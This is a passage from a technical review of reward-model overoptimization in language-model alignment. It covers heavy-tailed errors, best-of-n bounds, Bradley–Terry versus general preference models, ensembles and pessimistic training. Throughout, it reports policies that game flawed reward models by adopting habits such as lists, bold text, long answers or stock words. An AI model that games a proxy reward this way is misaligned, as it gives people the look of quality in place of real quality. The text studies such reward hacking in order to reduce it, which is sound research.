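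Selecting responses by score has a similar weakness. If the error is independent of gold quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually returns the average gold quality of the selected responses to the base policy's average, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. The rare-class example roughly illustrates this. If the class had an average gold value of 0 instead of −2, the best-of-n curve would still turn down, falling to 0.84 at n = 1,000 and eventually to 0.

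Independent errors with light tails are much safer. Tilting multiplies each response's probability by e^(β·(gold + error)), which equals e^(β·gold)·e^(β·error). When gold and error are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of gold. Tilting on the proxy therefore improves gold quality exactly as much as tilting on gold itself at the same β, though with a larger KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that gold quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if gold quality has no upper bound and both gold and error have light tails. Their statement is slightly too broad because they count exponential tails as light. An exponential-tailed error can make Z infinite while average gold quality is still modest, so the result requires error tails thinner than exponential.

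The error's independence from gold quality matters as much as its thin tails. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, gold quality is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with gold quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Many of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Average gold quality is 0.74 among responses scoring at least 1, but 0.34 among those scoring at least 3. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit is actually 1, because mediocre responses with higher gold quality need smaller errors to reach the threshold. With either limit, the average cannot keep growing as the threshold rises, as it would if the error were independent.

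Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy.

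If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are dependent, so the responses that a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. The rare class with gold value −2 is also both overrated and bad. Kwa and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

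Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a smaller reward model, the proxy, after raising the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-n would select the same responses. But when they used the stretched scores in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Stretching the scores left the proxy's ranking errors unchanged but made the highest-scoring errors more influential.

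Their remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

1/(α − 1) · log(average of (π/π₀)^α over responses from π₀).

The Rényi penalty raises the probability ratio to a power, so it heavily penalises making very rare responses common. For α = 2, the two moves that add 0.15 and 0.0003 nats of KL would add 11.5 and 18.4 nats of Rényi divergence. In the experiments, the gold score usually rose and levelled off under this penalty. The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalty, because Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same coefficient for every α and the divergence never decreases as α increases. The Rényi runs may have done better partly because the penalty was stronger.

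Bounding the Rényi divergence also provably limits how far the average proxy score can rise, for tails as heavy as e^(−t^θ) with any θ > 0. For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most log n, so the average proxy score can rise no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). These bounds apply only to the proxy score and don't guarantee that gold quality improves.

### Coverage and the number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much harm best-of-n can do when the proxy's average error is known. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on responses from the base policy. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as under the base policy. The mean squared error on the selected responses is therefore at most n·ε², and the mean absolute error is at most √n·ε.

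Suppose gold quality is either 0 or 1, and the proxy is exact except on one response in a thousand, where it is off by 1. Then ε² is 0.001. The bound on the average error is 0.03 for a single draw, 0.32 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 1,000, where it no longer guarantees anything.

Drawing too few responses is also costly, because the draws may not include a good one. Huang and colleagues measure this risk by coverage. For a target policy π*, they define C as the average of π*/π₀ over responses from π*. If π* is the base policy restricted to correct answers, and 5% of the base policy's answers are correct, C is 20. When n is large enough relative to C, and gold quality lies between 0 and R, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most a constant times

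R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √n·ε.

More draws shrink the part that depends on coverage and enlarge the part that depends on error. Even at the ideal n, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, and that no method can guarantee a shortfall below √C·ε/4 on every problem with C of at least 16. Ignoring constants and coverage, an ε of 0.01 gives 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best possible method. Like the ceiling set by dataset size, the limit on all methods applies however the proxy is used.

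Best-of-n comes close to this limit when π*/π₀ is never much larger than its average. That holds when π* is the base policy conditioned on a correct answer, because the ratio is then the same for every correct answer. A KL-penalized policy has no such general guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite their earlier proof that it can miss the best possible rate no matter how strong the penalty is.

A proposed method called inference-time pessimism achieves the best possible rate. It weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, then samples a response according to those weights. The weights grow linearly with the score, whereas tilting makes them grow exponentially. A separate parameter sets how strongly the method favours high scores, so drawing more responses doesn't push it further into the tail.

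Huang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and science questions, using the correctness of the final answer as the gold measure. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base policy, Mistral-7B, with up to 8,192 responses per question.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +22.5 | +25.4 |
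| Llama, 3 billion | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +63.7 | +53.2 |

The pessimism results use the best setting of its parameter, while best-of-n always used all 8,192 responses. Even so, pessimism did worse than best-of-n with ArmoRM, and it helped most with the weakest reward model. On one closely examined question, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so drawing more responses could only help there. All four reward models give each response a single score, and only one left accuracy below the base policy's. But correctness can't be cyclic, so this comparison doesn't show how much cyclic preferences would add.

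### How a few bad comparisons become a habit

Very few examples in a real dataset can lead a reward model to overrate a class of responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, removed those containing lists or bold text, and then added pairs that differed only in formatting, in which the formatted response always won. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for format.

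| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | List version scored higher | Bold version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 biased ones were enough to give the model a clear bias toward lists.

Optimizing against a reward model biased toward bold text and lists made both more common. Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 responses instead of sampling one raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on a policy that rarely used bold text. PPO raised its share of responses with bold text from 0.4% to 22.7%, and repeated rounds of DPO on its own responses raised it to 26.9%. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that a policy can change its formatting much more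 easily than it can improve its content.

These experiments show how a proxy's flaw spreads, but they don't show overoptimization in the full sense, because the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over three rounds of DPO. GPT-4 is a doubtful gold measure here, though, because it favoured the version with bold text in 89.5% of test pairs and the version with a list in about 76%.

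Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found the same biases in a more flexible preference model. This published model, which reads both responses together, favoured bold text 97% of the time and lists 93.5% of the time. A published Bradley–Terry model favoured bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5% of the time. The comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can learn shortcuts even if it doesn't have to give each response a single score.

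They also reduced the bias while keeping the Bradley–Terry formula. They split the score into two parts, training one to track formatting and the other not to correlate with it. In a model trained on unfiltered data, this cut the bias toward lists from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair that contained lists or bold text reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the model less accurate.

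### Repairs that keep the Bradley–Terry formula

If the Bradley–Terry formula caused most overoptimization, methods that keep it and only treat its errors more cautiously should do little to reduce the problem. Ensembles are a useful test because they expose only some kinds of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on the same comparisons, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. All five would therefore tend to share errors caused by the formula or by flawed labels, but would differ in their errors where the data didn't determine the reward.

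The paper compares three ways of combining the scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting half their variance from the mean. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented any visible overoptimization. Both methods raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization with the noisy labels.

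With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

In this setting, errors that varied with the random seed caused much of the damage. A richer preference formula would not directly address those errors. But like other experiments with a scalar gold model, this experiment excluded cyclic preferences. An ensemble of Bradley–Terry models would not reliably detect the errors that cycles cause, because all its members could make the same errors.

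Subtracting the variance has a theoretical justification. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over a response's reward and looks for the worst plausible alternative, with a KL charge for moving away from the original distribution. If b sets the size of that charge, the resulting pessimistic reward is

−b·log(average of e^(−r/b)).

For a normal distribution, the pessimistic score equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, so subtracting half the variance corresponds to b = 1. At that setting, if the ensemble's scores for the rare class average 8 with a variance of 16, the pessimistic score is 0 and the class loses its advantage. If every member scores the class at 8, the variance is zero and the pessimistic score stays at 8.

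Shared errors therefore limit what an ensemble can do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. An ensemble's members don't have to be fully separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three scoring layers and found that this also countered the decline in gold reward seen under standard PPO.

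Changing how a policy is trained can reduce overoptimization even when the reward model stays the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. Tilting a policy k times in succession at strength β gives the same result as tilting it once at kβ, so in theory training with resets should match a single run with a weaker penalty. The proxy scores were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Some of the damage therefore depends on the course of training, which is not part of the formula for the ideal policy.

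In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) looked for shared errors and penalised them while training a 35-billion-parameter policy against Bradley–Terry reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 responses with their scores and could write a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Another model checked every response for these habits, and each one it found lowered the response's score by 0.5 points. Penalties that no longer applied were dropped.

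| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised the peak on both tasks and removed about three-fifths of the fall. The model that wrote them also judged the main counselling results, but the pattern was similar when Kimi K3 was the judge. The penalty results are weaker evidence about the cause than the ensemble results, because the penalties add new information about quality and could suppress a bad habit whether it came from the formula, the data or the choice of responses to compare.

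Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They paired high-scoring responses that had none of the listed habits with responses that had at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000. Average accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, mostly because the policy picked up habits that were not on the earlier list.

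Some of these habits would be hard for any model of pairwise preferences to detect. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic". Any one of these replies or stories may be good, but the policy produces too many of them. A general preference model that compares two responses to the same prompt has no information about this repetition either. Baldo and colleagues gave the counselling reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

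## Data and coverage that richer preference models need

A general preference model has more to learn from the same labels than a Bradley–Terry model. For 100 responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry model estimates 99 score gaps. An unrestricted table of win probabilities has 4,950 entries, one for each pair. If labels are scarce, the entries will be noisier than the scores, and an optimizer may exploit the noise.

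### What pooling saves

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, estimate the size of this effect in a toy example. A prompt has K responses, and annotators label every pair n times. A scalar reward generates the preferences, though by a linear formula instead of the logistic one:

P(i beats j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j.

The rewards lie between −1/4 and 1/4 and sum to zero.

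The pairwise estimator treats each pair separately and uses i's share of the n votes against j. The scalar estimator gives each response the score

r̂_i = (1/K)·Σ_{j≠i} (i's share of the votes against j − 1/2)

and predicts a win probability of 1/2 + r̂_i − r̂_j. Each score pools votes from K − 1 comparisons, so much of the noise averages out.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent votes, a vote share is off by a or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2na²). Adding this up over all M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs and setting the total to δ gives a bound for the whole table. With probability at least 1 − δ, no entry is off by more than

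√(log(2M/δ)/(2n)).

For the scalar estimator, the error in a predicted probability is at most the sum of the errors in two scores. Applying the same inequality to the K scores gives

√(2(K − 1)·log(2K/δ)/(nK²)).

The bound for the pairwise table is larger than the bound for the scores by a factor that grows like √K. With K = 100, n = 100 and δ = 5%, the bounds are 24.7 percentage points for the table and 4.1 for the scores. The factor is about 6, so the table would need 37 times as many labels to match the scores' bound.

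In this example, the actual errors differ by about as much as these upper bounds do, so the gap isn't just due to one bound being looser. If all 100 responses are equally good, the standard error for one pair is 5 points with the table and 0.7 points with scores, a ratio of √(K/2). If a developer then picks the response that seems to do best against one fixed opponent, its estimated win rate will typically be about 62% from the table and about 51% from the scores, when the true rate is 50%.

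The difference disappears if the opponent is drawn uniformly at random from all K responses. The average of row i of the table, with 1/2 for the comparison of i with itself, is 1/2 + r̂_i. Both estimators then rank the responses identically, so for any n, best-of-n picks the same response under either one. The table's extra noise matters only when some opponents are weighted more heavily than others, as in a Nash game.

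The example also favours scores by assuming that a scalar reward generates the preferences. Suppose instead that the true probabilities differ from the best scalar fit by a root mean square of b. With many responses and win rates near 50%, the table becomes more accurate than the scores once the number of labels per pair, n, exceeds about 1/(4b²), which is 100 if b is 5 percentage points and about 600 if b is 2. Xing's corrected estimate of the misfit in Chatbot Arena votes corresponds to roughly 2 points. Preference datasets rarely have close to 600 labels for one pair of responses, so if preferences among responses are as close to scalar as those votes, scores would usually be more accurate than an unrestricted table.

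Preference models for language don't learn a separate number for every pair of responses. A General Preference Model with 16 numbers per response describes 100 responses with 1,600 numbers, so it also pools information across comparisons, and any neural preference model shares its weights across responses and prompts. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise preference model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. They did this for two networks and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. In three of its four categories, the two kinds of model were within 2 points of each other. On reasoning, which was scarce in the training data, the pairwise model was 6.5 points more accurate with one network and 7 points more accurate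 with the other. The richer model therefore didn't show the predicted loss in average accuracy, although average accuracy is a poor guide to tail errors.

### Errors in an ensemble of general preference models

Formenti and colleagues also measured the errors of real general preference models. They relabelled UltraFeedback comparisons using a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the gold judge. They then trained five small General Preference Models, each on about 10,000 comparisons from its own set of prompts. These models represent each response with 16 numbers, so the √K argument doesn't apply to them directly.

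On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction disagreed with the judge 24.3% of the time. This error rate rose from 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed least with one another to 40.6% in the tenth where they disagreed most. An average prediction close to 50% was an even better warning sign, with an error rate of 47.5% in the tenth of comparisons closest to 50%. Some of these errors may come from near-ties, where the judge's single verdict is unreliable.

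Optimization can make such comparisons more common. Formenti and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against the ensemble. The Leader wrote a response, and the Follower read it and wrote an alternative. Training rewarded the Follower for making the ensemble disagree and the Leader for preventing disagreement. They set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the copies' comparisons exceeded before training. After training, 33.7% of new comparisons exceeded it.

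They then asked the judge for 11 verdicts on each of a sample of comparisons. The share that both exceeded the threshold and reversed the judge's preference rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. However, the share of all comparisons that the ensemble got wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The search concentrated errors where the ensemble disagreed, which is useful for choosing what to label next.

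Formenti and colleagues trained no Bradley–Terry ensemble for comparison, so the experiment can't show that richer models make larger errors. An error rate of 24.3% isn't unusual, since Ye and colleagues put the accuracy of Bradley–Terry models in practice at around 70%, though on different data.

### Covering one good policy

Both the number of labels and the choice of responses to compare matter. When a scalar reward exists, a pessimistic learner can work with surprisingly narrow data. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels about as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its lowest value relative to the base policy under any of these functions, then picks the policy with the highest score.

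Let V be a policy's true value, L its pessimistic value and π̂ the learner's choice. If the true reward is among the functions the learner kept, then for any other policy π*,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) = V(π*) − (V(π*) − L(π*)).

The first inequality holds because the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The final bracket is the uncertainty about π* alone. The data therefore need to be sufficient to estimate the value of one good policy accurately, but not the value of every policy the learner might choose.

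*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for Bradley–Terry preferences. With n comparisons between the base policy's responses, the shortfall from π* shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the coverage measure from the earlier best-of-n bound. The constant factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The method behind this guarantee, χPO, is a version of DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty:

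half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses from π₀.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone lets the ideal policy make a response up to e^(βR) times as likely as under the base policy. With the extra penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + βR. For βR = 5, this lowers the limit from about 148 to about 6.

In a summarization test judged by GPT-4o, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline after one pass through the data and 38.0% after four. χPO's win rate fell less, from 56.5% to 48.0%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, DPO won 0.5% of comparisons after four passes, while χPO won 51.6%. Both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, so χPO's different penalty prevented most of the damage without changing the preference model.

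### Covering the opponents as well

Under general preferences, a policy's value depends on its opponent, and a Nash policy π* must win at least half of its comparisons against every opponent. Uncertainty about π* therefore includes uncertainty about how it would perform against opponents that never appear in the data.

Three responses are enough to show the problem. The base policy gives A half the time and B the other half, and never gives C. All the comparisons come from the base policy. There are two possibilities:

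| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Case 2 | 50% | 0% | 75% |

The Nash policy always gives A in case 1 and always gives B in case 2. The data cover it well in both cases, because the base policy gives that response half the time. But in both cases each label comparing A and B is equally likely to favor either one, so a learner can't tell the cases apart however many labels it has. Its best policy is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. A and C each beat that policy 58.3% of the time in case 1, and B and C each do in case 2.

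The Bradley–Terry model would rule out both cases, because two evenly matched responses must do equally well against C. If the data covered the best response, a learner could give either A or B without losing anything.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves the general result with a similar pair of problems. The base policy produces each response at least half as often as a Nash policy does, and the learner must choose between only two candidate preference models. No matter how many comparisons the learner is trained on, in at least one of the two problems some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

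The proof adapts a result on two-player games from Cui and Du (2022), *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* In their example, one player picks a row and wants a high payoff, while the other picks a column and wants a low one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | Not in the data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the missing payoff is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The best compromise is for both players to mix evenly, but their possible gains from switching strategies would still total 0.25 in either game. Swapping the players in a preference game only swaps the win probabilities. This game lacks that symmetry, so general preferences needed a separate proof.

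A condition that Cui and Du call unilateral concentration is sufficient. It requires the data to include each player's equilibrium strategy paired with every strategy the opponent might use. They prove that no weaker condition on coverage is enough in general. If there are K possible responses and the Nash policy always gives the same one, the condition requires only comparing that response with each of the other K − 1. But a developer doesn't know in advance which response that is, and a language model has far too many possible responses to compare it with all of them.

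Ye and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for a pessimistic learner with general preferences. Its shortfall also shrinks like √(C/n), but C is now the worst case over all opponents. They argue that this C is probably very large for language models. As evidence, they cite training runs in which the tuned policy made its responses, on average, more than e^25 times as likely as the base policy did. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 nats between two chat models from the same family. This evidence is indirect, because their C measures how much the preference model's errors can grow from the data to the new comparisons. A network that generalizes well could keep C small even when the probabilities differ enormously.

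They propose collecting labels throughout training so that the learner can choose comparisons that fill the gaps. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* instead uses a fixed dataset and gives a self-play version of χPO. This version requires weaker coverage than unilateral concentration, but more than coverage of one good policy.

### Whether preference models depend less on the data

Munos and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a preference model essentially doesn't depend on the distribution of its training data, whereas a reward model does. They expect this to be especially useful when developers alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons.

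Their argument holds for a model that can represent every win probability and has unlimited labels for every pair. Each prediction then converges to its true value, regardless of how often other pairs appear. A misspecified Bradley–Terry model lacks this property, which is why it ranked A and B in the wrong order in the earlier four-response example. But 1,000 comparisons from that example would include about 20 between A and B, enough for a table of win probabilities to identify the winner of that pair almost every time.

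Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data or an approximate model, the quality of each prediction depends on how many comparisons lie nearby. The claim also fails for pairs with no data, such as A and C in the coverage example. The claim therefore describes a preference model's limiting behaviour on pairs that the data cover, while the lower bound concerns pairs that the data miss.

A KL penalty can shrink the second group. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Nash game in which both players pay a KL penalty for leaving the base policy. Because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, neither player's best policy can make a response more than e^η times as likely as it is under the base policy, where η sets how hard to optimize. An opponent can't use responses that the base policy never gives, so the construction in the lower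 bound no longer works. Data that cover the base policy are then enough, even for general preferences, and the learner doesn't need pessimism.

The drawback is the number of comparisons the theorem requires. For an error of at most ε, it is a multiplier times C·log(N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of candidate models, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures how well the data cover pairs of the base policy's responses.

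| η | Largest increase in a response's probability | Multiplier, Bradley–Terry | Multiplier, general preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 120 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 1,800 | 2.3 billion |

For large η, the multiplier grows roughly like e^(2η) for Bradley–Terry and e^(8η) for general preferences. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a better proof might narrow the gap. The increase of e^25 that Ye and colleagues cite would need an η of at least 25, where neither guarantee is useful in practice. The result shows that light optimization removes the coverage problem in principle, but it gives little reason to expect the same under the heavy optimization that produces falling curves.

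### Pessimism against covered opponents

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, point out that ordinary pessimism can backfire when preferences are general. In their example, the data show that response 1 always beats response 2 but include no comparisons with response 3. A pessimistic learner with a scalar reward would avoid response 3 because it might be bad. In a Nash game, the opponent may play response 3, and the learner has to allow for the possibility that it beats everything else.

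Let p₁ and p₃ be the probabilities that the learner's policy gives responses 1 and 3. If the opponent plays response 3 and it beats both of the others, the learner wins only p₃/2 of the time. If the opponent plays response 1 and it beats response 3, the learner may win only p₁/2 of the time. The safest policy sets both probabilities to 1/2, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25%. Half the time, this policy gives response 3, which no annotator has ever judged.

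Their remedy is to limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then use only responses 1 and 2, so the best policy always gives response 1. In general, the resulting policy beats every covered policy at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of the time. Here ε is the most that two preference models consistent with the labels can differ, on average, over pairs like those in the data. The constant C sets how far a covered policy may stray. Any policy that makes no response more than √C times as likely as the data do will qualify.

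This guarantee is weaker than a Nash policy's, since an opponent the data doesn't cover may still win easily. It is also loose. If covered policies may double a response's probability, so that C = 4, and plausible models differ by 1 percentage point on average, the guaranteed win rate is only 10%. Still, the guarantee restores the useful property of pessimism with scalar rewards that good coverage of one rival policy is enough to compete with it.

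The practical algorithm, P3O, trains a policy and a preference model against each other. The policy learns to beat a moving average of its own past versions. The preference model learns to lower the policy's win rate, but is penalized for departing from its original predictions on responses like those in the data. It can therefore change its predictions with little penalty only on responses unlike those in the data. PRPO is the same algorithm with a Bradley–Terry reward model in place of the general preference model.

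Gupta and colleagues tested both on summarization, with a 770-million-parameter policy, and on helpful dialogue, with an 8-billion-parameter one. A prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results. The comparison included two methods that don't use pessimism. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, used a Bradley–Terry reward, and Nash-EMA, a self-play method from Munos and colleagues, used a general preference model.

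| Method | Preference model | Pessimism | Win rate over the base policy | Signs of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Bradley–Terry | No | Levelled off lower on both tasks | Long summaries, and nearly all dialogue answers were lists |
| Nash-EMA | General | No | Lower on summaries, similar to P3O and PRPO on dialogue | Long summaries, and over half of dialogue answers were lists |
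| PRPO | Bradley–Terry | Yes | High, with no later decline | Few |
| P3O | General | Yes | Higher than PRPO, with no later decline | Few |

Gupta and colleagues also tested DPO, which got substantially worse with prolonged training. On dialogue, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA both produced answers 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Nash-EMA's high win rate on dialogue seems to reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. When the judge was asked to value conciseness as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

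KL divergence from the base policy was a poor indicator of how much the outputs had degraded. On summarization, REINFORCE produced the overlong summaries even though it stayed closer to the base policy than P3O and PRPO did.

Gupta and colleagues didn't use the limit on opponents in their language model experiments. P3O approximates that limit by mixing the opponent with the policy that generated the data, and they set that policy's share to zero because it was similar to the base policy. They tested the limit only in small games with three responses. It worked well when the rarely sampled response was poor, but when that response was good, methods without pessimism could do better.

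The pattern of exploitation suggests that pessimism mattered more than using a general preference model, though Gupta and colleagues take P3O's lead over PRPO as evidence for general preference models. Adding pessimism curbed answer length and the use of lists with either type of preference model, whereas Nash-EMA's general preference model didn't prevent long answers on either task. The comparison isn't exact, because REINFORCE and Nash-EMA also differ in what they optimize.

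## Experiments that swap the preference model

One could test the Bradley–Terry formula directly by fitting two preference models to the same comparisons, optimizing a policy equally hard against each, and seeing which policy's gold reward starts to fall sooner. Best-of-n suits this test because its KL divergence depends almost entirely on n, so two policies with the same n have moved about equally far from the initial policy. Researchers have run parts of this test, but their best-of-n experiments mostly compare ways of learning a single score. They have tried general preference models mainly in forms of training where equal optimization is harder to define.

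### Best-of-n with a single score

Sun and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 12,000 training runs on six language models and separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They compared the Bradley–Terry model with their proposed classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it was preferred. Both models took fixed text embeddings as input. For the classifier, they tried a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

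A gold reward model labeled the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between their gold scores. Values of β from 0.5 to 10 made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. At n = 500, the classifiers generally raised the gold score more than the Bradley–Terry model did, and with β = 1 they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

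These labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly at every β, because the gold scores multiplied by β are valid Bradley–Terry scores. The classifiers therefore didn't do better by correcting a wrong assumption about preferences. They probably did better because they were less sensitive to noisy labels, which reduces estimation error. The results also can't show which model overoptimizes less. Testing a single n, at about 5.2 nats, gives only one point on each curve, and a low gold score there could mean the curve rises slowly or has already peaked.

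Sun and colleagues also kept the models fixed and changed which responses the gold model compared. In one setup, they drew ten responses per prompt and labelled only the two that ranked in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to raise the gold score at all. Pairing responses from different prompts widened the quality gaps and substantially improved the results. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt pairing made much less difference. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps about as narrow as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

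Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, plotted a curve for n from 1 to 405. They kept the Bradley–Terry loss and also trained the network to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The two tasks share the whole network except for their output layers. After training, a developer can ignore the predicted ratings and optimize the Bradley–Terry score alone. The method changes what the network learns from but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption behind the score.

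The reward models had 2 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy, the gold score fell as n grew. With the Bradley–Terry score from the jointly trained network, the gold score kept rising up to n = 405. Under PPO, the gold score rose slowly and then declined with the ordinary proxy, but rose throughout with the jointly trained one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then made the test harder by taking the training comparisons from a different dataset than the test prompts. They used ratings only for responses that already appeared in the comparisons, so the ratings added labels but no new text. The joint model again did best. Averaging the scores of two separate networks, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, did worse under best-of-n than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, even the Bradley–Terry model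 showed no clear overoptimization in this test.

In these experiments, the curve for the Bradley–Terry formula fell with one training signal and rose with another, and a larger network also removed the visible fall. However, the curves stop at 5 nats and might turn down beyond that point. In a separate test on RewardBench, adding ratings of 20,000 responses to 40,000 comparisons raised the Bradley–Terry score's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0%. Using 400,000 comparisons without ratings gave 68.2%.

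Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem. It guarantees that a response's average attribute score is at least c times its Bradley–Terry score minus a constant ε, so a high Bradley–Terry score should imply good attributes. But the theorem assumes bounded features, so both scores are bounded and some ε always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem doesn't establish.

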